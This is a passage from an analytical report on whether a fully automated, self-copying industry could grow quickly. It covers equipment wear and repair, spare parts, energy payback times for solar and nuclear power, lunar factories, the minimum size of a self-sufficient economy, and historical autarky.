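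Binder's growth estimates already include depreciation, but at a fixed annual rate, regardless of how much the equipment is used. That is reasonable for buildings and pipelines, which decay mainly through weather and corrosion, but machines with moving parts wear roughly in proportion to use. Binder calculates that if all wear rose with output, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower at emergency utilisation, the level that plants could sustain in a national emergency. It would be about 9 points lower at the theoretical maximum, with every plant running all day, every day. Since Binder's final estimate of growth at that maximum is 95% a year, losing 9 points would lengthen the doubling time by only about a month.

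Frequent robot repairs would not change the result much either. Binder assumes that robots work nearly round the clock. If they spent 90% of their time repairing one another, the economy would need ten times as many robots, which is roughly the same as each one costing ten times as much. In Binder's pessimistic case, robots and computing both cost ten times as much, and the economy still doubles in just over two years at today's utilisation. The amount of repair work is therefore unlikely to prevent fast growth if robots can do all of it.

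### Why some repairs resist automation

Finding a fault can take much longer than fixing it. The Space Station has leaked air for years through cracks in a tunnel in its Russian section, and by mid-2024 the leak had reached its highest rate so far. The American and Russian space agencies had shared metal samples, welds and investigation reports. They had narrowed their search to the welds but still did not know the root cause, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. Their main precaution was to keep the hatch to the tunnel closed whenever possible.

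Reaching the fault is often a large part of the job. Stromgren, Escobar and colleagues, in *Predicting Crew Time Allocations for Lunar Orbital Missions*, found that a spacewalk from the Station takes an average of 23.1 hours of crew time to prepare, 9.0 hours to carry out and 7.4 hours to finish afterwards. The spacewalk itself takes less than a quarter of the total. A robot could skip some of this work, such as the 13 hours crews spend breathing oxygen and exercising in their suits beforehand, but it would still need access to the faulty part. On Earth, a repairer may have to cool and empty a furnace before replacing its lining, or dismantle half a machine to reach one bearing.

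Rare faults are the hardest to prepare for, and a large industry has many of them. Turyshev allows for about 400 routine maintenance tasks a year in the one-megawatt data centre. If robots complete 99% of these, including retries, four a year need outside help. A cluster 1,000 times larger would have 4,000 such cases a year, or 40 if the success rate rose to 99.99%. Turyshev considers it speculative that robots could route loose cables or recover from severe structural damage without human control, and suggests that occasional visits by people might become worthwhile at tens of megawatts, and permanent staff at several hundred megawatts or more.

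Better AI would weaken this argument. A human technician may meet a particular fault once in a career, whereas robots could share a record of every fault any of them had seen. They could also search every manual and test many possible explanations in simulation. But new designs bring faults that are not yet in the record, and even a very capable AI cannot diagnose a crack that no sensor can detect.

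Repair tools need maintenance too. A worn gripper may drop a part, and a gauge that has drifted may let a bad part through inspection. Unless the workshop checks its gauges regularly, a small error in one could spread to every machine the workshop repairs.

### Spares and redundancy

Some replacements are predictable, such as a filter that crews change every 30 days, but random failures are not. Piontek, Owens and colleagues (2024), in *Supportability Concepts for Crewed Deep Space Exploration*, warn against treating a part's mean time between failures as its lifetime. If the risk of failure is the same at every age, 63% of parts fail before reaching that mean.

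The risk of running out of spares also grows with the number of different parts. If a system needs 100 kinds of part and has a 99% chance of carrying enough spares of each, it has only a 37% chance of carrying enough of them all. No crewed mission has gone 200 days without resupply, and a trip to Mars would last 700 to 1,200 days.

Larger systems need proportionally fewer spares because random variations in the number of failures partly cancel out. Turyshev's data centre has 200 computer modules, of which 12 fail in an average six months. To be 99% sure of having enough until the next delivery, it needs 21 spares, or 75% more than the average number of failures. A data centre 100 times larger needs only about 7% more than its average. An industry with general-purpose fabricators can store even fewer spares, because it can make many rare parts when they fail instead of keeping one of each.

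Replacing a whole module is also much easier for a robot than finding and fixing the fault inside it. Turyshev allows 1 to 1.5 hours to swap a 25-kilogram computer module. The design includes a complete reserve unit, which can take over in a day if one of the ten main units fails, whereas a replacement from Earth might take 180 days. But a self-copying industry still has to do the difficult work of repairing the old module in a workshop or making a new one in a factory.

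Redundancy helps most when combined with repair. Suppose a plant needs one working pump but runs two, and each fails on average once every 1,000 hours. Without repairs, both will have failed after an average of 1,500 hours. If a robot can fix a broken pump in ten hours, the average time until both are broken at once rises to about 51,500 hours, or nearly six years. This assumes the pumps fail independently. Two pumps with the same manufacturing defect or faulty software may stop together, so a spare of a different design can be more useful than an identical one.

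Von Neumann studied the corresponding problem for computers, and in 1952 he showed how to build a reliable machine from components that sometimes give wrong answers. The simplest method runs three copies and takes a majority vote. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Because the device that counts the votes can also make mistakes, von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of wires and used many voting devices in parallel, so that no single one was essential. In one version, the machine can be made as reliable as desired if each component errs less than about 1% of the time, though each bundle may need thousands of wires.

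This result makes it plausible that a self-copying industry could have reliable control systems without perfect chips. It does not solve the problem of wear, because von Neumann assumed components that make occasional errors but keep working, whereas a worn-out bearing stays broken until something replaces it.

### Equipment made to be thrown away

Another strategy is to build flimsy machines that take few resources to make, run them until they fail and recycle the remains. Fast growth makes this more attractive. Suppose a durable machine takes one unit of output to build, makes one unit of equipment a year and lasts ten years on average. An industry made of these machines has a *p* of 100% and a *d* of 10%, so it grows at 90% a year. A flimsier machine does the same work but takes only half a unit to build and lasts two years on average. An industry made of these has a *p* of 200% and a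 *d* of 50%, so it grows at 150% a year. It grows faster, even though its machines wear out sooner, because each one takes less output to build.

Once growth stops, the durable machine is the better choice, because replacing it takes 0.1 units a year, compared with 0.25 for the flimsy one. A self-copying industry might therefore start with short-lived equipment and switch to durable equipment as it approached its final size.

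Recycling saves much of the mining and smelting. Living cells do something similar when they break down damaged proteins and reuse the amino acids. But melting down a machine recovers only its materials, so the industry has to repeat all the shaping and assembly. It must also separate the materials, since copper left in scrap steel makes the steel more likely to crack during rolling.

Replacement needs also depend on how much is discarded with each failed part. Turyshev expects 24 computer modules, totalling 600 kilograms, to fail each year. Discarding the surrounding five-tonne unit each time would use up 120 tonnes a year, roughly twice the mass of the whole data centre. Throwing away a whole machine makes more sense if it consists of steel frames and plastic gears than if it contains imported chips, unless robots can move the working chips to the next machine.

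## Could such an industry power its own growth?

Ford's River Rouge works ran on coal from the company's own fields in West Virginia and Kentucky, according to Freitas and Merkle. Burning the coal supplied heat and raised steam for electricity. Coke, made by baking the coal, removed the oxygen from iron ore in the blast furnaces. An industry with energy closure must likewise supply its own electricity, furnace heat and reducing agents, which are substances such as carbon or hydrogen that remove oxygen from ore. It must also be able to build whatever supplies them.

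Electricity can do all of this work. It can heat a furnace, split water to make hydrogen for reducing iron ore, or strip the oxygen from aluminium ore directly in a bath of molten salt. The sun can also supply some heat directly. In the lunar factory that Freitas and Zachary describe, robots pave the ground by melting soil with focused sunlight. Mobile machines need a store of energy as well as a source. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a chapter of the NASA report, gives each 2.2-tonne mining robot enough solar cells for its average load of 660 watts, plus a fuel cell for peaks of up to 10 kilowatts, such as when it rescues another robot. A solar-powered industry would therefore have to make electric furnaces, electrolysers and batteries as well as panels.

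### Why payback time limits growth

The energy payback time, *T*, is how long a power system takes to produce the energy that was needed to build it. Suppose an industry's generators deliver *E* units of energy a year. To grow at a rate *g*, the industry has to add generators that deliver another *gE* a year, and building them takes *gET*. It cannot spend more energy than it has, so

*gET* ≤ *E*, which means *g* ≤ 1/*T*.

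*Thermodynamic limitations to nuclear energy deployment as a greenhouse gas mitigation technology* (Pearce, 2008) derives the same limit for nuclear power. If reactors take five years to generate as much energy as was used to build them, and their number grows by 20% a year, building new reactors uses all the energy they produce.

With a payback time of one year, growth cannot exceed 100% a year, at which rate the industry would double in just over eight months. Growing that fast would require using all its energy to build more generators. An industry that needed half its power for other things could grow by at most 50% a year and would take nearly 17 months to double. Replacing generators that last 20 years on average would lower the 100% limit by five percentage points.

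An industry can exceed this limit if it gets energy from outside, as solar manufacturing did for about a decade. Michael Dale, a Stanford researcher, said in Industrial Info's *Inside Power* that the solar industry was doubling every two years or less, so it installed new panels before the old ones had repaid their energy. At that pace, any payback time longer than about 2.9 years leaves a deficit. According to Golden (2013), in *Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer*, the industry in about 2008 was using 75% more energy than its panels produced, and it probably did not produce more than it used until 2012. Coal supplied much of the difference by powering the furnaces that melt silica rock at about 1,650 °C. A self-copying industry on Earth could use fossil energy in the same way while it was small.

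Thinner silicon wafers and less waste have since shortened the payback time. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) puts it at about one year, depending on location, and the market's growth at about 27% a year. If installed capacity grows that fast, making new panels takes roughly a quarter of the output of the existing ones. However, the usual payback calculation credits a panel with the fuel a power station would have burned to make the same electricity. This can make solar look better than it would be in an industry with no fuel to save.

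### Growth with today's power stations and panels

Binder's *The AI industrial explosion* calculates a payback time for every sector of the economy. For steel, this is how long the steelworks must run to make all the steel that goes, directly or indirectly, into a second set of steelworks. The calculations use US input-output tables and assume that robots and computers do all the work and that plants run at emergency utilisation. The second column of figures is for an economy that replaces fossil fuels with electricity from large solar farms.

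| Sector | Payback, current energy sources | Payback, all-electric with solar |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 30 days | 572 days |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

Switching from gas to solar makes the power sector's payback time 19 times as long, at about 1.6 years. A gas-fired power station needs little equipment for its output because its fuel already contains the energy when it comes out of the ground. A solar farm has to collect energy over a large area, and the industry has to build the whole farm in advance. The switch cuts the economy's maximum growth rate from 1.15 a year to 0.48, which lengthens the doubling time from about seven months to 17.

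Part of the gap between 1.6 years and the one-year estimate may come from using prices to measure energy. Golden reports that installation, wiring, inverters and permits made up a third of a solar system's cost but only 13% of the energy that went into it. Binder's figure also counts the equipment in the factories that make the panels.

Free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only modestly. When Binder sets all energy inputs to zero, the rate rises from 1.15 to about 1.5, a doubling time of five and a half months. Machine tools, steel and other equipment then limit growth. But 1.5 is about three times the rate of the solar-powered economy, so an industry that gives up fossil fuels has a strong reason to find a kind of solar power that is quicker to build.

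### A solar farm designed to last one year

Most of the material in a solar panel is there to protect it outdoors for decades. A fast-growing industry has less use for durability, so Binder designs a system to last one year instead of 25. The design assumes plentiful robot labour and several decades of engineering progress, but only known physics.

The panel is a plastic film about as thick as a human hair. Robots would unroll it on the ground and fasten it with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, including the staples, compared with more than 10 kilograms for an ordinary glass panel. It contains two layers of perovskite, a class of crystal that absorbs light so strongly that a layer half a micrometre thick is enough. The upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower one absorbs near-infrared.

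Binder expects each square metre of solar panel at a sunny site to deliver an average of 40 watts over day and night. Making a square metre takes about 4.1 megajoules, half of which goes into the plastic. In about 28 hours, the panel delivers as much energy as it took to make.

The rest of the system takes more energy to make than the panels. Iron-air batteries store power for the night by turning iron ore into metal, and release it by letting the metal rust again. They waste 45% of the energy, compared with 10 to 15% for lithium-ion batteries, but take far less energy to make. Aluminium cables on steel towers carry the power 1,000 kilometres. For each watt that reaches the user, the panels take 0.15 megajoules to make, the batteries 0.17 and the cables, converters and towers 0.57, for a total of 0.90 megajoules. A watt is one joule per second, so the system delivers that much energy in 900,000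 seconds, or 10.4 days.

More than half of that is due to the distance between the factory and its solar farm. A factory next to its solar farm would have a payback time of 4.3 days, or 1.7 days if it worked only while the sun shone. Over 1,000 kilometres, leaving out the batteries lengthens the payback time, because the line has to be thick enough for the midday peak and then carries nothing at night.

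Almost all of the improvement over today's panels comes from using less material. Better chemistry could not have achieved it, since the best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy and have barely improved in decades. If every material in Binder's design took the minimum possible energy to produce, the energy payback time would still be 3.4 days.

### From ten days to sixteen

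With a payback time of 10.4 days, an industry could double every week if nothing else took time or energy. Binder makes two corrections to this estimate.

The first is for delay. Energy spent *τ* days before a solar farm starts up could have gone into equipment that was already growing, so each unit counts as *e*^(*gτ*) units, and the limit becomes

*gTe*^(*gτ*) = 1.

The average delay in this design is 2.4 days, mainly because a farm finished at sunset has to wait until morning. Refining copper and nickel takes about a week, but those metals account for only about 4% of the energy.

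The second correction accounts for the energy used to build the factories. An aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build, and the metal it makes in a year takes 62 terajoules to produce, so the cell needs about 16 days to make metal that takes as much energy to produce as the cell took to build. That hardly matters if the cell runs for decades. But in an industry that doubles every fortnight, the average cell has been running for only about three weeks, and building it raises the energy needed to make the aluminium by well over half. Binder estimates the same quantity for 36 processes. The payback time in days becomes 10.4 + 154*g*, where *g* is the daily growth rate. Since *g* is one divided by the payback time, the industry grows by 5.4% a day. Finally, the factories take two to five weeks to build.

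| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to build the power system | 7 days |
| The same, with delays | 9 days |
| Energy for the power system and its factories | 13 days |
| The same, with delays | 16 days |

These figures assume that the plants are close together. Even if transport and waiting added 12 days to every link in the supply chain, the doubling time would still be no more than about a month.

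The factory estimates are the least certain part of the calculation. Binder used the AI model Claude to estimate each plant's weight and construction time. Per unit of output, most of the largest contributors are estimated to be between one and six times lighter than the current US average for their sector, although two are heavier and the trucks are 19 times lighter. As a check, Binder repeated the calculation with the equipment US industry uses now and got a doubling time of 32 days.

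Sixteen days is a limit set by energy alone, and other sectors would probably be slower. Machine tools have a payback of 29 days and could not double in less than 20 days using present methods. In the model with free energy, doubling took more than five months because every sector had to expand at once. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up with the power supply but is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips.

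### What is still missing from the design

Nobody has made the panels. Their assumed efficiency of 25% is not extraordinary, since Philipps and Warmuth report that commercial silicon panels are now just under that level, and laboratory cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28%. It is harder to make such cells by the square kilometre and have them survive outdoors for a year behind a few micrometres of aluminium oxide and some plastic, because perovskites break down when wet. The battery is also unproven, because the catalyst Binder chose has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests and would have to last nearly 9,000.

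The design would still work if the panels were somewhat worse than assumed. They account for only 1.8 days of the 10.4, so if they took three times as much energy to make, the payback time would rise to 14 days. Panels that failed after six months would do little harm while the industry was doubling every few weeks, because most panels in use would be newer than that. If thin panels did not work at all, the payback time would be closer to the present one of a year.

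Caesium and iodine, which go into the perovskite, would run short first. By Binder's figures, known reserves of both would be gone once the system supplied 60 to 70 terawatts, between three and four times the world's present energy use. Iodine is plentiful in seawater, though more expensive to extract, and Binder thinks a caesium-free design should be possible. Tin and nickel reserves would last until about 500 terawatts, and copper until about 1,100, when the panels would cover nearly a fifth of the world's land. These figures assume that the industry recycles its panels, all of which it has to replace each year.

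### Fossil fuels, reactors or sunlight?

Fossil fuels are the quickest way to start, because the equipment exists and coal supplies both heat and a reducing agent. But fossil fuels cannot support many doublings of energy use. Known reserves hold about a trillion tonnes of carbon, very roughly 70 years' worth of energy at today's rate of use. After six doublings of that rate, they would last about a year, and the carbon dioxide would become a serious problem long before then.

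Pearce cites energy payback times for nuclear power of 1.5 to 92 years for ore containing 0.1% uranium, and longer ones for poorer ore, because extracting the metal takes more energy as the concentration falls. Those estimates come from a 1985 study and are hard to reconcile with the energy needed to make a reactor's materials. Pearce lists 36,000 tonnes of steel and 480,000 tonnes of concrete for a 1.1-gigawatt plant. By Binder's figures for the energy used to make steel and concrete, the plant would generate enough energy to produce them in about nine days at full power. The remaining energy goes into precision components, fuel, waste storage and eventual demolition. The energy needed for fuel depends heavily on the enrichment method. The method that the United States relied on in 2008 used at least 24 times as much electricity as centrifuges do.

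Construction time is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the builders spend their energy an average of two years before the reactor starts. With a payback time of nine days, the formula for delays gives a doubling time of about five months, compared with six days if construction were instant. Robots might build reactors faster, but a large reactor produces no power until it is complete, whereas a solar farm can start up one section at a time.

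Waste heat would eventually limit the use of both fuels. Pearce reports an estimate that energy use from sources other than the sun would warm the Earth by 1 °C if it reached 130 times its level in 2000, or seven doublings. Solar panels mostly use energy that the ground would have absorbed anyway, although dark panels on bright desert add some heat. The Earth receives about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight, nearly 10,000 times what people use. Binder's system would run out of land after eight or nine doublings from present world energy use. Wind and hydroelectric power would reach their limits much sooner, and nobody has built a fusion power station.

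### Two weeks of darkness

The Moon has no coal or oil, and at most sites the night lasts two weeks. The NASA team gave its factory a roof of solar cells. *LMF Solar Canopy Power Supply*, an appendix to the team's report, describes the design. The seed needs about 1.7 megawatts. At 150 watts per square metre, that takes a circle of cells 60 metres in radius, the same size as the factory floor. The canopy weighs 22 tonnes, including transformers and cables, and can expand with the factory.

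In the basic design, the factory stops at night, so each working year takes two calendar years. The appendix lists many ways to keep it running, including batteries, flywheels, nuclear reactors and power beamed from orbit, but the team did not study them in depth.

Stopping every night may be less wasteful than it sounds. Running the seed through one lunar night takes about 600 megawatt-hours. Binder's iron-air batteries are designed to be cheap to make, but enough of them to store this would weigh about 1,400 tonnes and need a supply of oxygen. A second 100-tonne factory would double the output just as running through the night would, even if both factories stopped every night. A battery on Earth can be used daily, but one on the Moon would be used only about 12 times a year.

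A better site would avoid most of the problem. Some peaks near the lunar poles are in sunlight nearly all the time, and Space Settlement Progress' *A vision for industry on the Moon* describes a proposal to put solar towers on them, some taller than the Statue of Liberty. Slides from Carleton University's *Self Replicating Machines 2* suggest beaming power from the peaks into the dark craters beside them, where the soil is about 5.6% ice. But the peaks are small, so a growing industry would soon have to spread to places with long nights. Space Settlement Progress' *Modeling an ISRU-based energy storage system for sustainable lunar electricity production* describes a computer model of an energy storage system that uses local materials. The system appears practical at up to 100 kilowatts and beyond, but the NASA seed needs 1,700 kilowatts.

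The factory would also have to make its solar canopy from lunar soil. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* lists silicon, aluminium, oxygen, phosphorus and boron as the high-purity materials for solar cells and chips. Silicon, aluminium and oxygen are among the most common elements on the Moon. Phosphorus and boron are scarce, but a solar cell needs only traces of them.

The most direct way to get silicon and metals from regolith, the loose dust and rock on the Moon's surface, is molten regolith electrolysis. This process melts the regolith and uses an electric current to separate the oxygen, so it needs no carbon or other reducing agent. In late 2024, NASA's Kennedy Space Center and the company Lunar Resources ran it in a vacuum for nine hours on 25 kilograms of artificial lunar soil, according to *Large-Scale Demonstration of Molten Regolith Electrolysis for Oxygen Production*. The run produced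 an average of 0.07 kilograms of oxygen an hour, for a total of about 0.6 kilograms, or roughly 6% of the oxygen in the soil.

Blue Origin is developing the same process into a system called Blue Alchemist, meant to turn soil into solar cells, power cables and oxygen. The design has passed its critical review, and the company planned to demonstrate it working autonomously in a simulated lunar environment in 2026 (collectSPACE). Maana Electric reports that it has made solar cells from silicon extracted with its own lunar process, and plans to seal them in glass made from soil.

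In 2025, researchers at the University of Potsdam made solar cells without purifying silicon, by melting artificial moon dust into glass and coating it with perovskite. Optics & Photonics News' *Perovskites and Moon Dust Could Power Lunar Settlements* reports a 99% saving in transport weight and an efficiency of 23%, although the journal's publisher described the efficiency figure as a projection. The perovskite would be a light vitamin part shipped from Earth, and the Moon has no damp air to spoil it. For energy closure, the factory would also have to make the furnace that melts the glass and the machines that coat it.

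## How small can a self-sufficient industrial economy be?

A solar farm can be almost any size, because half as many panels deliver half the power. A steelworks or a chip factory is much harder to shrink, and so is the workforce that knows how to run it. The minimum size of an automated economy would depend mainly on its equipment, although most estimates for industrial economies count people.

### From 110 people to a billion

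In 2010 the science fiction writer Charles Stross asked how many people it takes to maintain, but not necessarily extend, present technology. His upper bound was about a billion. According to Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?*, he chose that number because it covers North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and the industrial zones of China. The blog's own casual guess is that if the world had only a billion people, mostly from rich countries, they would be about 15% poorer.

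In an argument quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, Stross based his lower bound of 100 million people on the number of specialists an industrial economy needs. He thought that civil aviation alone might need half a million people. Even a field with only 500 experts has to train about 20 new ones a year if careers last 25 years, and it also needs teachers and extra trainees to allow for dropouts. Training becomes more wasteful as fields get smaller. A field with five experts needs a recruit only once every five years, but someone has to be ready to teach that recruit.

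Stross's lower bound of 100 million people is an informed guess, because he did not add up the specialists. If half the population works, 100 million people could staff 100 sectors the size of his aviation industry, but he did not show that modern technology needs that many sectors.

The economist John Quiggin used history to estimate how many people a modern economy needs in *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* (John Q, 2025). In the late twentieth century, the rich countries of the OECD made nearly everything a modern economy requires, apart from some imported raw materials, and their population did not reach a billion until 1980. Quiggin also estimated that about 600 million people would be enough today: 400 million in the United States, 100 million abroad who produce its imports, and another 100 million who supply those workers. Both figures are upper bounds on the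 minimum, since an economy that works with 600 million people might also work with far fewer.

At the other extreme, a mathematical model of a Mars settlement gives a minimum of 110 people, the smallest group with enough time to do all the work that survival requires. In the model, larger groups save time by sharing equipment and specialising. If a job takes a lone settler *r* hours a year, each member of a group of *n* spends *r*/*n*^(*x*) hours on it, where *x* depends on the job. For making oxygen, *x* is 0.7, so 1,000 hours for a lone settler become 40 hours each in a group of 100. For building habitats, *x* is 0.3, and they become 250 hours each.

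The calculation appears to contain an error. With ten hours a day for sleeping, eating and washing, and a quarter of the settlers unproductive, 44% of all hours should be left for work, but the model uses 31%. Correcting this would bring the minimum below 110. More seriously, the hours for each job are rough guesses. The model simply assumes that the settlers can make solar cells, vehicles and space suits without computers or robots. Stross thought it took hundreds or thousands of people to design and build a space suit.

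Stross's lower bound is nearly a million times the Mars figure, mainly because the two estimates assume different societies. He wanted to keep airliners, universities and modern medicine, whereas the Mars settlers share a dome and grow their own food. Their industry makes iron, glass and simple solar cells, but no chips. They also start with a finished base and have centuries to develop a modern society. A group that had to last only 20 years could rely largely on stored spare parts and would need hardly any industry. A self-copying industry run by AI would need modern chips indefinitely, so in this respect it is closer to Stross's case.

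### Can a small group keep its skills?

Small populations may also lose skills they already have. The best-known example, from *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004), is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had hundreds more. Bone tools disappeared from the Tasmanian archaeological record about 3,500 years ago.

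Henrich explained this with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners fall short, but a few do better than their teacher, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*),

where *α* is how far a typical copy falls short, *β* measures how much copies vary, and *N* is the number of learners in contact with one another. A large group is more likely to include someone who improves on the teacher. Simple skills can survive in a small group, but a skill that is hard to copy declines unless *N* is large enough.

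Henrich estimated that Tasmania's 4,000 or so people included 800 to 1,000 effective learners of any one skill. Under the formula, a skill survives among 1,000 learners only if *α*/*β* is below about 7.5. With 4,000 learners, the limit rises to 8.9. Because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of learners, *N*, each increase of one in *α*/*β* multiplies the number required by 2.7.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected both the model and the example. They argued that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and were easier to make than the baskets and bark canoes they kept making. A group that loses its best teachers can also compensate by practising more. Six of eight studies that tested population size alongside other explanations, such as environmental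 risk, found that population size had no effect on the complexity of tools or culture.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that many of those studies counted the wrong population, because the relevant number is how many people exchange information, which may be far more than the members of one group. They also cited laboratory experiments in which larger groups kept or improved skills better. But when Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) had successive groups build paper planes, in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, the smaller groups improved most. The evidence for a link between population size and technology is stronger for farmers and herders than for hunter-gatherers. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found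 that larger populations had richer and more complex sets of tools across 40 farming and herding groups.

Specialisation could make a large society vulnerable in the same way. Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza (2023), in *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, simulated societies divided into guilds that each keep their own tools. Above about 800 people, a society with ten guilds had more tools than one without guilds. But the number of tools in a small guild was unstable, varying between 12 and none in a guild of ten people, while a guild of 1,000 stayed within about 7% of its maximum. The exact numbers depend on made-up rates of invention and loss, but the results support Stross's concern about niches, because a country of millions may depend on a few dozen people for one essential process.

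None of the Tasmanian evidence involves writing. After *The Tasmania Effect* (Farrell, 2010) connected Henrich's argument to Stross's estimate, readers disagreed about whether manuals would solve the problem. One pointed out that every technical device was first built without a manual. Another replied that the first builders could rely on existing suppliers and experts, so they had only one new thing to work out at a time. Both points seem right. An industrial society could probably recover a few lost skills from documents, but recovering thousands at once would be much harder.

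### Why small plants cost more

Equipment sets a minimum too, even if every skill survives. A plant's minimum efficient scale is the smallest size at which its cost per unit comes close to its lowest level. To estimate what a plant of a different size would cost to build, chemical engineers use the six-tenths rule:

new cost = old cost × (new capacity/old capacity)^0.6.

Geometry explains much of this. A tank's capacity depends on its volume, but its cost depends mainly on the area of its walls, so cost would rise with capacity to the power of two-thirds. Control systems also cost nearly the same for a small plant as for a large one. The exponent varies between types of plant, and the rule becomes unreliable for very large changes in size.

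For example, an ammonia plant that opened at Waggaman, Louisiana, in 2016 cost about $850 million and can make 800,000 tonnes a year. By the six-tenths rule, a plant with a tenth of the capacity would cost about $210 million. One with a hundredth of the capacity would cost about $54 million, or 6.3 times as much per tonne of capacity. A self-copying industry might need only the smallest plant, because most ammonia goes into fertiliser, which an economy without farms would not need. Mines would still use explosives made from ammonia, and chemical plants would still turn it into nitric acid.

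| Plant | Yearly capacity | Approximate cost | Cost at a tenth of the capacity, by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steel mill (Nucor, Missouri) | 345,000 tonnes | $250 million | $63 million |
| Ammonia plant (Waggaman) | 800,000 tonnes | $850 million | $210 million |
| Advanced chip factory (TSMC's original plan for Arizona) | 240,000 wafers | $12 billion | $3 billion |

The steel mill is near the lower end of the sizes companies find worthwhile, although foundries use much smaller furnaces for special jobs. The mill melts scrap, so an industry that started with ore would need a separate plant to make iron.

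The last column is probably too optimistic for the chip factory. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps on dozens of kinds of machine, and the factory needs at least one of each. The most advanced lithography machines cost well over $100 million and can expose more than 100 wafers an hour, but a factory that needed only ten wafers a day would still have to buy one. Factories for older types of chip are far cheaper, but they also need a full set of machines.

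A self-copying industry has no competitors, so it could use plants below their minimum efficient scale and accept slower growth. Suppose that at full scale it makes new equipment equal to 100% of its stock each year and loses 10% to depreciation. If every plant has a fraction *s* of its full capacity, the six-tenths rule implies that equipment per unit of output rises by a factor of 1/*s*^0.4. The industry's growth rate is then

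*g* = *s*^0.4 − 0.1.

| Capacity of each plant | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 90% | 9 months |
| One-tenth | 30% | 2.3 years |
| One-hundredth | 6% | 12 years |
| One-thousandth | −4% | Never |

In this example, an industry at about 1/300 of full capacity can only just replace what wears out, so it cannot grow. Above that size it can grow, and its growth speeds up as its plants get larger. Slower production or faster wear would raise this minimum size.

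### When the workers are machines

Automation would remove most of Stross's training problem. Once an AI can run a chemical plant, its owner can copy it to every other chemical plant and keep a backup. Each specialty would need enough robots to do the work, but no universities or steady supply of students to replace retiring experts. An industry without passengers could also do without most of civil aviation.

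AI would first have to learn the skills that industry depends on, and some of them may not be written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know which settings prevent which faults. His co-author Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on such knowledge by the time AI has to manage without humans, because automating those jobs is profitable. AI systems may also become good enough at experimenting to work out the rest. Lee's example shows that AI systems can't copy a skill until somebody has captured it, though this has to happen only once for each skill.

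With the training problem gone, the minimum size of the economy depends on how much equipment it needs. That depends on the number of different kinds of plant, which input-output tables do not show. If a self-copying industry needed 1,000 kinds, and the smallest sensible plant of each kind cost $250 million on average, about the same as the steel mill, the plants would cost about $250 billion in total. That is 0.5% of the value of America's buildings and equipment.

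An industry with only one plant of each kind could not copy itself quickly. If the average plant contained 10,000 tonnes of steel, a single mill like Nucor's would take 29 years to make the steel for a second set of plants. Building 28 more mills would reduce this to one year and cost only $7 billion. Materials that every plant uses in bulk therefore add little to the economy's minimum size, because their producers quickly reach an efficient size. Most of the waste would be in plants that make rarely used products, because these plants would stand idle or be inefficiently small.

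Robots would not add much to the cost either. Nucor's mill was planned to employ about 250 people. If each of 1,000 plants had that many robots, the 250,000 robots would cost $7.5 billion at $30,000 each. The plants cost over 30 times as much. Binder calculates that a robot at this price could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked round the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour. One reader of Quiggin's post guessed that, with enough automation, 500,000 to a million people could support an advanced civilisation, which is of the same order as the number of workers in this example.

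An industry could start with less than $250 billion if every plant were smaller. The plants would cost about $63 billion at a tenth of the capacity and about $16 billion at a hundredth. However, the doubling time would lengthen, as in the earlier example. NASA's 100-tonne lunar seed is much smaller because its designers hoped to replace most specialised plants with a few flexible machines.

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The full-scale cost would be $15 billion with 300 kinds of plant at $50 million each, and $2.5 trillion with 5,000 kinds at $500 million each. Stross's lower bound of 100 million people points towards the upper end. That many people would have $15 trillion of buildings and equipment at the American average of about $150,000 per person, and if a tenth of that served self-reproduction, the minimum would be $1.5 trillion.

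Chips are the main reason to expect the minimum size to be large. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, has about 5,000 suppliers. Many of them could share plants, but others make things that almost no other industry uses.

Older production methods might allow a self-sufficient economy to be smaller. *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* finds that American industry used more labour and less equipment per unit of output in 1947 than in 2017. Cheap robots could make some of those older methods attractive again. But American industry made no microchips in 1947, so an AI population could not rely on 1947 methods alone.

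## What happened to countries cut off from trade?

Wars, sanctions and deliberate policy have pushed several countries towards autarky, which means having little or no foreign trade. These countries had to make the goods they had once imported, smuggle them or go without. Their experience shows which goods are hard for a whole country to replace, although none of them was completely cut off or trying to build a self-copying industry.

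### Two early cases

In December 1807, the US Congress banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports and foreign ships from loading cargo in the United States, hoping to make Britain stop seizing American vessels. The embargo lasted until March 1809. *The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (Irwin, 2005) reports that exports of American goods fell from $49 million to $9 million in a year, while imports for use at home fell from $85 million to $45 million. Imports fell less than exports, partly because Congress let ships already abroad bring cargo home.

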